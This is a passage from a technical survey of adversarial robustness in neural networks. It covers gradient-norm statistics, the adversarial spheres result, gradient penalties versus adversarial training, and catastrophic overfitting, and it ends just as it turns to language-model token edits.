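Suppose a network's gradient norm is 0.01 at 99% of inputs and 100 at the other 1%. The median is 0.01 and the mean is 1.01. If every margin is 1 and the network is roughly linear between each input and the decision boundary, the boundary is about 100 away from most inputs and 0.01 away from the rest. Dividing the margin by the mean norm gives a distance of about 1, which is wrong for every input. An attacker who can choose which input to alter will pick one with a large gradient norm.

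The mean gradient norm doesn't rank networks reliably either. Suppose a second network has the same margins as the first and a gradient norm of 1 everywhere, so the two means are almost equal. Perturbations of length 2 can change all of the second network's predictions but only 1% of the first's. If perturbations are limited to length 0.1, they can't change any of the second network's predictions but can still change 1% of the first's.

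Huang (2026) makes the same criticism of margins, boundary distances and robust accuracies in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, and argues that none of them alone shows how the share of vulnerable inputs grows as the perturbation limit rises. For the first network, that share is zero up to a limit of 0.01, then 1% until the limit reaches 100, when all inputs become vulnerable.

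### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A histogram of gradient norms would show the 1% of inputs with large gradients, but not an error region that contains almost no inputs and is close to almost all of them. Gilmer and colleagues built an artificial task to study such regions, in work that later papers cite as *Adversarial Spheres*.

Each input is a point in 500 dimensions. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The right answer depends only on the point's distance from the origin, so it is always unambiguous.

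A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. A PGD search that started from random points on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The search rescaled the point after each step to keep it on the inner sphere, where its true class stays the same. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. An attacker who could leave the sphere would reach the ideal boundary after moving 0.15, but points there belong to neither class.

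When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist. With 100 dimensions, it found errors about 0.7 away.

A simpler network shows how so accurate a classifier can have errors so close. It squares its hidden units, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

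where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it too made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range. The paper's text counts 325 wrong coefficients and estimates an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

A typical point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all 500 coordinates, so the mistakes in individual coefficients cancel and the sum is close to the average coefficient. An attacker can shift the length into coordinates whose coefficients exceed 1 until the sum passes 1. With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct coefficients, so errors on this task are avoidable.

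### Why a tiny region can be close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit on the average distance to the nearest error that depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions, n. In outline:

1. Of all regions covering a given share of a sphere, the one furthest from a random point on average is a cap, which is the part of the sphere beyond a flat slice. This is an isoperimetric inequality.
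2. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap holding a share μ of the surface therefore begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.
3. A typical point has a height near zero, so its distance from the cap is about the height at which the cap begins.

In 500 dimensions, a cap holding 0.1% of the surface begins at a height of 3.09/22.4, or 0.14. About two thirds of all points are between 0.09 and 0.18 from the cap, and 99.9% are within 0.28. On a sphere in three dimensions, a typical point is 1.37 from a cap with the same share of the surface.

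The table gives the distance from a typical point to the cap. The last two columns use the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Share of the sphere misclassified | n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| one in a million | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| one in a billion | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.015 |

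Reducing the error rate increases the distance only slightly. To double it from 0.14 to 0.28 in 500 dimensions, a network would have to reduce its error rate from one in a thousand to about one in three billion.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum the theorem allows. But the theorem does not fully explain the network with errors 0.18 away. That network made no mistakes on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so it very probably misclassifies fewer than three in 10 million of them. An error rate that low would allow an average distance of at least 0.22.

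The proof does not use derivatives, so it also covers functions that are flat at nearly every input. One example is a score that depends only on the height of a point on the 500-dimensional sphere. The score is 1 up to a height of 0.137, falls linearly to −1 at 0.139 and stays there. The slope is 1,000 inside that band and zero elsewhere, and the band holds about 0.015% of the surface. About six times in seven, a test set of 1,000 points would have none in the band, and every measured gradient would be exactly zero even though a typical point is 0.14 from an error.

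The limit also applies to a function with a small slope everywhere. If its Lipschitz constant is 1 and it misclassifies 0.1% of the sphere, the margin at a typical point has to fall to zero within a distance of about 0.14, so the margin there is at most about 0.14.

### Whether real images are spread out enough

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to attributing the nearby errors to the data in this way, because real images do not fill their space evenly. Neighbouring pixels are similar, and they become more similar as resolution increases, so images occupy a smaller part of the space and should be easier to classify. They conclude that the errors probably come from the classifiers.

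Gilmer and colleagues had found support for this objection on MNIST. They sliced off 1% of the digits along the direction in which the data vary most. If a classifier made all its errors in that slice, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error would be 6.59. That distance was only 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, and about 5.0 for the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which had a higher error rate of 1.4%. A network can therefore become much more robust on MNIST without becoming more accurate.

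The direction of a slice greatly affects its average distance from the digits. A slice along a direction in which digits hardly vary contained 0.01% of them but was only 0.084 away on average. A sphere has no such directions, because its points vary equally in every direction.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this check into a general method that looks for a region containing a chosen share of the images, with as few other images as possible within reach of a perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations, their regions are everything outside a set of boxes drawn around dense clusters of images. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better regions by taking everything on one side of a single flat boundary. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with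 changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Error region | Images inside it | Images inside or within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| boxes | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| flat slice | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| boxes, matched to the network below | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| Madry and colleagues' network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

If images were as concentrated as points on a sphere, any region holding 5% of them would be within reach of nearly all the others, but only about another 1% of images are within reach of the flat slice. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of vulnerability on these data sets.

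That conclusion is geometrically sound, but we can learn little from it about how robust a trained network can be, because no real classifier would make its errors there. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two Gaussian clusters. The error region that allows the most robustness is a slice on the far side of one cluster, where the right answer is most obvious. Trained networks tend to err where people disagree about the label. When Zhang and Evans searched only for regions with that much disagreement, the best achievable robustness on CIFAR-10 was much lower than earlier estimates.

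Another line of work bounds how tightly the images of one class can cluster. In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues treated images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Suppose a class's probability density never exceeds U, and the classifier assigns that class less than half of the cube. Then an image of the class is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

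1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If U is 1, the bound is 99.3% at ε = 1, in any number of dimensions. But U is enormous for real images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. For photographs of seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−0.80 × 3,072). A volume that small implies a density so high that the bound gives no information until ε reaches about 28, enough to change every pixel value by half the brightness range.

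They report even smaller boxes at higher resolutions, but those estimates are less reliable. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 coordinates, and they generated only about 30,000 images per class. With so few images per coordinate, the narrowest sides of the box look narrower than they are.

Even so, higher resolution made attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at several sizes and recorded the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed photographs, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4 brightness levels at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400 by 400. They leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem, gradients grow with image size whatever the data, which suggests that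 the networks are responsible.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The concentration argument is better justified for images with added Gaussian noise, because the noise spreads them out as the proof requires. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image on five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The median distance from a noisy copy to an error was close to the maximum possible given the network's error rate on noisy images.

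Errors may also lie close to every input but outside the set of inputs that the task produces. In their artificial visual task, Kindermans and Staats found that ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere. Most of the adversarial errors were on images that the task could not produce, so a larger test set would not have found them.

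### Gradients on training and test inputs

Measuring gradients on the training set makes a network look more robust than it is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to up to 256 by 256 pixels and tracked the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. After about 50 passes through the data, the norm fell steadily on training images and stopped depending on image size. On test images, the norm rose as training continued and scaled with the square root of the number of input coordinates, as it does before training. They suggest that networks revert to their initial behaviour away from the training examples.

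Softmax saturation probably explains part of the gap, and it may also explain part of the similar gap that Srinivas and colleagues found. Here, the cross-entropy on test images rose while the error rate fell, as would happen if the logits kept growing.

But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because attacks could also change the prediction on a growing share of test images, and rescaling the logits doesn't affect that share. Stopping training when the test cross-entropy was lowest gave networks that were less accurate but considerably more robust.

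Gradients at test images still overstate robustness. On the largest images, the average slope between a test image and its adversarial version was about twice the gradient norm at the test image.

### What better statistics can repair

Measuring on held-out inputs removes the advantage that training examples have. Quantiles can show rare steep inputs, especially quantiles of the margin divided by the gradient norm, because that ratio estimates the distance to the decision boundary. In the example where 1% of inputs are steep, the lowest 0.5% of ratios are all 0.01, which is the distance an attacker would exploit.

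The quantile has to describe the inputs that fail after the smallest changes. The 90% figure that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use describes the more resistant images, so two networks can share it even if one fails on half its images after a much smaller change than the other. A curve showing the share of inputs with an error within each distance avoids having to choose a quantile.

Finding rare inputs also requires a large test set. If a kind of input occurs once in a thousand, a test set needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If none of 10,000 test inputs has a large derivative, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.03% of all inputs do.

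An overall quantile can hide a badly affected group. If the 1% of inputs with large derivatives all belong to a group that makes up 2% of the data, half of that group is vulnerable. Reporting the figures for each class or group reveals this, if someone knows which groups to check.

These statistics describe only the inputs in the sample, and an attacker's input can be unlike any of them. Novak and colleagues' networks, for example, were more sensitive far from the training digits than near them. Better statistics also don't help with the score that is flat outside a thin band on the sphere. Its gradient is zero at 99.98% of inputs, so the median, the 99th percentile and the 99.9th percentile are all zero on held-out data. Finding its errors requires searching around each input or computing a bound that covers the whole ball.

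## What happens when networks are trained to have small derivatives

Besides measuring derivatives, researchers have trained networks to make them small, which is a stricter test of the derivative as a measure of robustness. If large gradients cause vulnerability, shrinking them should remove it. But training may shrink the measured gradient and still leave inputs close to the data that the network gets wrong.

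### The gradient penalty and adversarial training

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at an input x and g its gradient there. To first order, the worst perturbation δ of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the dual norm. Suppose training gives equal weight to each original input and its perturbed copy. The objective is then

½[ℓ(x) + ℓ(x + δ)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖

The right-hand side is ordinary training plus a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this equivalence for any norm. When the perturbation is limited in the ℓ∞ norm, the penalty uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) generates the perturbed copy. Training only on perturbed copies doubles the penalty to ε‖g‖. Bishop's random noise also led to a gradient penalty, but one proportional to the squared noise level and the squared gradient norm.

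The formula is accurate only when ε is small, as the toy classifier shows. At (0.5, 0.5) the loss is 0.349 and its gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 1.99. If each pixel can change by ε = 0.01, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0199, and the actual rise is 0.0204. With ε = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.199 and the actual rise is 0.251. The logits are exactly linear here, so all of the error comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy.

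Many studies penalize the squared norm, (λ/2)‖g‖², instead. Finlay and Oberman derive this version from an attacker who may use a perturbation v of any size but whose gain is reduced by ‖v‖²/(2λ). To first order, the most such an attacker can gain after this reduction is (λ/2)‖g‖². Squaring also makes inputs with large gradients dominate the penalty's effect on training, because each input's contribution is proportional to its gradient norm.

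### Double backpropagation and its cost

To minimize a gradient penalty, training needs the derivative of ‖g‖ with respect to the weights. Since g is itself a derivative, this involves second derivatives. The usual method is double backpropagation, which Drucker and Le Cun introduced to improve accuracy on new data:

1. Run the network forward to get the loss.
2. Run backpropagation as far as the input to get g.
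3. Compute the penalty from g.
4. Differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights, working back through all the operations of steps 2 and 1.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) counts the linear operations needed to train with a penalty on the whole Jacobian. A network with n layers and C outputs needs 2n − 1 + C(3n − 1), including those for the ordinary weight gradients. One output takes about as many operations as five passes through the network, and 1,000 outputs take about 600 times as many as one. For ReLU networks, a modified algorithm removes almost a third of the operations. Penalizing the gradient of the loss avoids the growth with C, because the loss is a single output.

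Finlay and Oberman found double backpropagation too slow for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. They compute the direction d of the gradient, treat it as fixed, and penalize

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

for a small step h. This takes two ordinary rounds of backpropagation, and on CIFAR-10 networks it was about 50% faster. It also changes what the penalty measures. Because h is not infinitely small, the penalty includes some of the loss's departure from linearity, which Finlay and Oberman regard as an advantage. In effect, their method compares the loss at each image with the loss at a slightly perturbed copy, so it is partway to adversarial training.

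### Early tests against weak attacks

Papernot and colleagues mentioned double backpropagation as a possible defence when they proposed defensive distillation. Ross and Doshi-Velez were among the first to test it, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They used a squared ℓ2 penalty to train small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and images of letters in many typefaces. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training nearly tripled it.

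The networks trained with the penalty resisted FGSM examples made for other networks, and at large perturbations they usually did better than an adversarially trained network. They did much worse against examples made specifically for them. Ross and Doshi-Velez conclude that the penalty improves robustness at least as much as adversarial training, but that conclusion relies heavily on transferred, single-step attacks. Their adversarial training also used only FGSM, and they chose the strength of the penalty by its performance against transferred FGSM examples.

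They also ran a small study with 11 people, using an attack that changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts a chosen digit. When the attack targeted the network trained with the penalty, people judged the chosen digit the most plausible label for 16.4% of the altered images, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. This suggests that an attacker had to alter the digit itself rather than add faint noise, although the attack had no tight limit on the size of the change.

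Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order theory more directly. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks of one design, each with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalty, single-step adversarial training, or seven-step PGD training, and varied the strength of each method. They plotted each network's average loss-gradient norm against its vulnerability to PGD. The points fell close to a single curve, so networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever training method was used. When they matched a penalty's strength to the corresponding perturbation size, the penalty and adversarial training also gave almost the same gradients and accuracy.

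The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms made almost no difference, because the two were proportional across all these networks. A penalty aimed at one kind of attack therefore also protected against the other.

This is the strongest evidence that average gradients can rank networks by robustness. But the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.5% of the brightness range (about 1.3/255), roughly a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. First-order theory should work best for such small changes. All the networks also had the same architecture, so the result doesn't show that gradients can rank networks of different designs.

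### The penalty on larger networks

Finlay and Oberman compared their finite-difference penalty with seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, including one that needs no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training hours |
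| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty made the network more robust, and the varied attacks make gradient masking an unlikely explanation. Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training and put the gap at about five percentage points, but at 8/255 the best adversarially trained network was 12.7 points ahead. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 also beat both networks trained with the penalty in all three accuracy columns, so the penalty's only advantage was that training took half as long.

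Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a squared ℓ2 penalty took 34 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. The penalty raised top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's top five predictions, from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1%. The experiment had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

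### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later came much closer to matching the robustness of adversarial training. They first measured the loss gradients of published networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 for a standard Swin-B, an image transformer, and 37 for an adversarially trained Swin-B. They then asked how much of that robustness a network could gain by training to reduce the gradient, without using perturbed images.

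Starting from a pretrained Swin-B, they trained it for 100 passes through ImageNet to minimize

0.8 × loss + 1.2 × ε × (ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient)

with ε = 4/255, adjusted for the scaling of the inputs. Dividing by 0.8 gives the loss plus 1.5ε times the norm. To first order, this is the same as training only on adversarial examples with changes of up to 6/255. The table compares the result with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. The middle columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

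| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty alone achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with 63% of the computation. The accuracy gap between the two methods widened from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. A neglected second-order term would grow at roughly this rate, because it quadruples when the perturbation doubles. The comparisons at 1/255 and 2/255 may slightly favor the penalty, because the adversarial training was designed for 4/255.

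Several checks suggest that the robustness is real. AutoAttack includes a search that needs no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network left this network with 63.6% accuracy, while PGD run directly on it left 54%. If masked gradients had caused the apparent robustness, the transferred examples might well have worked better than PGD. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation limit grew.

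*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) independently tested the Swin-B that RobustBench lists under this work, and the model kept 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. That is within sampling error of the reported 51.6%, though the listing doesn't specify the training variant. An adversarially trained Swin-B from 2022 scored 38.8% on the same images, so the training recipe can matter more than the choice between a penalty and adversarial examples.

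The best ImageNet results are considerably higher. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust accuracies of up to 64% at 4/255. A Swin-L near the top of the list, which is a larger version of the same transformer, has 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% accuracy without an attack.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for training with the penalty and 42.1% for adversarial training. This small gap is less impressive than the ImageNet result because the adversarial baseline is weak. A faster form of adversarial training reached 44.5% on the same architecture in 2020.

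### Why the penalty needs smooth activations

Earlier gradient penalties had done worse on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function. Swin transformers use the GeLU, which resembles the ReLU but has no kink. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLUs or with SiLUs, which are also smooth. They briefly retrained each version to recover its accuracy, then applied the same penalty or adversarial training to all three. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

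| Activation | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, no attack | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation added about 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty, but only one or two with adversarial training. The likely reason is that changing a weight can switch a ReLU on or off, which makes the network's input gradient jump. The derivative of the penalty does not include these jumps, because the slope of a ReLU is constant on either side of the kink. The slope of a smooth activation changes gradually, so the derivative of the penalty includes that change.

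The ReLU network's low accuracy without an attack shows that training itself had failed, rather than producing an accurate network with misleadingly small gradients. Gradient penalties did make Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks more robust, but this network failed at the penalty strength needed to match adversarial training. Even smooth networks needed an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate, or their performance collapsed in a similar way.

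### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM can fail completely, although by the first-order argument it should have the same effect as a gradient penalty. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. A network gains some robustness early in training, then suddenly loses all its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting FGSM.

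"Fast is better than free" (Wong et al., 2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial images with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD. When each FGSM step started from the original image, the final network had 85.2% accuracy without an attack and 0% under PGD. Starting from a random point within the allowed range raised accuracy under PGD to 44.0%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. With a step of 16/255, it fell to zero again. Training with seven-step PGD reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for FGSM.

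In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured how gradient alignment changes inside a network when this happens. Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point in the ball around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated.

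| Measure on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0% |
| gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient keeps the same direction throughout the ball. Otherwise, the one corner it tests may be harmless even when other points in the ball are not. Suppose the loss rises by 3 halfway to that corner and then returns to its starting value. FGSM detects no increase, although a perturbation half as large causes an error. Training that lowers the loss only at that corner can therefore succeed by making the function more curved instead of flatter.

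This means the network has learned to make the linear estimate wrong, which it can do without making its gradient small. The training objective equals a gradient penalty only while the loss is nearly linear, and nothing in the objective keeps it that way.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters can fail like this. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

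### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because the training examples then cover the whole ball rather than just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so examples from the interior are not essential.

They propose instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear estimate more accurate. With a limit of 8/255, the average length is about what a plain FGSM step of 7/255 would give. Plain FGSM with that shorter step reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the version with a random start. Random starts also only postponed the problem, since they worked up to a limit of 9/255 but gave zero robust accuracy at 10/255.

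Perturbation length may not fully explain catastrophic overfitting. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) re-examined the role of noise and clipping, the step that moves a perturbation back into the ball. According to the survey of remedies in *SORA* (2026), the approach that followed uses larger noise and omits clipping, which makes perturbations longer but improves the results. Researchers are still studying the cause of the overfitting, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to changes in the weights.

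Catastrophic overfitting also depends on the data and the size of the perturbation. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern, but they trained only one network per setting. Using two PGD steps doesn't always prevent collapse. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, two-step training averaged 9.9% robust accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so only some of the runs collapsed.

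A true gradient penalty seems to avoid the problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on ImageNet with FGSM and random starts, and it collapsed after 43 passes through the data. By pass 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. The network trained with the penalty did not collapse. The penalty uses the derivative at the input itself, so bending the function farther from the input doesn't reduce the penalty.

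### Penalties on curvature and departures from linearity

The bound in terms of curvature implies that a small gradient protects an input only if the gradient stays small nearby. Several methods therefore penalize changes in the gradient.

- **GradAlign**, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, adds 1 minus the gradient alignment to the loss. It ignores the size of the gradient and penalizes only changes in its direction.
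- **CURE**, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalizes the squared length of the difference between the gradients at an image and at a perturbed copy. For a short step, this difference is approximately the Hessian times the step, so the penalty measures curvature in one direction.
- **Local linearity regularization**, from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), searches the ball for the perturbation δ at which the linear estimate is most wrong. It then penalizes both the size of that error, |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|, and the size of the linear term, |g·δ|.

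By the triangle inequality, the two terms in local linearity regularization add up to at least the change in the loss at δ. The method therefore reduces both the gradient and the departure from linearity. Like adversarial training, it needs an inner search, but with fewer steps. A two-step version kept 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255 and had an unusually high 90.5% accuracy without an attack. However, it used a larger network than most of the methods compared here.

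Andriushchenko and Flammarion added three different penalties to FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD, averaged over five runs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM alone | 0.02% | 0% |
| FGSM and squared gradient norm | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

For perturbations of 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse and gave similar results. At 16/255 the gradient penalty was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points, while CURE and GradAlign gave consistent results. Keeping the gradient small was enough for moderate perturbations, but keeping it stable mattered more for large ones.

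FGSM training already penalizes the size of the gradient whenever the linear estimate is accurate, so GradAlign can succeed with a penalty that only keeps the estimate accurate. In its original paper, CURE was used without adversarial examples and reached 36.3% accuracy under attack at 8/255. That is about 11 points less than it reached in combination with FGSM, even though the original test used a weaker attack.

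GradAlign made FGSM training about three times slower because it needs double backpropagation. Later methods are faster. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm that limits the perturbation, which adds only 2% to FGSM training time. With a noisy start and a term that rewards consistency, the method reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, within half a point of the best single-step methods in the same benchmark.

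### Is vulnerability mostly first-order?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude from their single curve that adversarial examples come mainly from large gradients. The Swin-B results support this conclusion, since training that reduced only the gradient at unaltered images raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from zero to 51.6%.

The opposite view is that the derivative stops being a good measure once networks are trained to make it small, an instance of Goodhart's law. Defensive distillation is an extreme example because it made gradients vanish but barely moved the decision boundary. A penalty on the loss gradient could in principle have the same result, since multiplying the logits by a large number saturates the softmax and makes the loss gradient small on correctly classified images.

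The attacks on the Swin-B rule out a purely cosmetic change of this kind. The label smoothing in the training recipe may have helped to prevent it. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1. An overconfident network's loss therefore still changes with its logits, and scaling up the logits eventually makes the loss gradient larger instead of smaller. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test whether label smoothing mattered here.

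A subtler form of Goodhart's law appears in their measurements. The table compares the three Swin-B networks on unaltered ImageNet images by the averages of the ℓ2 gradient norm, the Hessian's spectral norm and the normalized curvature. The linearity error measures how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points in the ball.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Linearity error | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
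| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0% |
| gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 0.000019 | 51.6% |
| adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 0.000008 | 56.1% |

The penalty also greatly reduced curvature, although it didn't target curvature. With smooth activations, making the gradient small at very many images apparently also makes it more stable around them. All the measures correctly separate the ordinary network from the two robust ones.

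But the two robust networks have the same gradient norm, even though their robust accuracy differs by 4.5 points. The difference appears in their derivatives only away from the images. Along the path to an adversarial example, the gradient and curvature of the network trained with the penalty soon rose above those of the adversarially trained one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalty may overfit to unaltered images, which would make the network seem more robust in measurements on those images than it is.

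The adversarially trained network nearly always had large loss gradients on images it misclassified before any attack, while the network trained with the penalty often had small gradients on the images it misclassified. The two networks' average gradients over all images can therefore be equally small for reasons that have little to do with how far correctly classified images are from the boundary.

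Training can also usefully change properties of the gradient other than its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalizing the size of the gradients, and it reached a robust accuracy of 35.0%. They interpret this as evidence that gradients resembling the image help to cause robustness. However, they do not report how large this network's gradients were, so the alignment may have worked partly by shrinking them.

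For small perturbations, the evidence favours the first-order account, provided that training reduces the actual derivative and the network is smooth enough to be trained on it. For larger perturbations, the gradient at the image is a less complete guide to how the network responds. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found a similar limit with a different penalty, which reduces the network's sensitivity along a set of directions recomputed at each training step without differentiating with respect to the input. This method takes less computation than three-step adversarial training, and tests with transferred attacks showed no sign of gradient masking, but multi-step adversarial training was still substantially better against large perturbations.

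## Language models and inputs made of discrete tokens

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and computes everything else from those vectors. The output has a derivative with respect to each embedding, just as an image classifier's output has one with respect to each pixel. But a person editing text can only replace, insert or delete tokens, and usually no other token has an embedding within 0.01 of the current one.

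Ordinary edits can still have large effects. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the examples in a prompt made a model's accuracy vary between 54% and 93%.

### The linear estimate of a word swap

Suppose an edit replaces a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′. If g is the gradient of the margin with respect to that embedding, then to first order

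change in margin ≈ g·(e′ − e)

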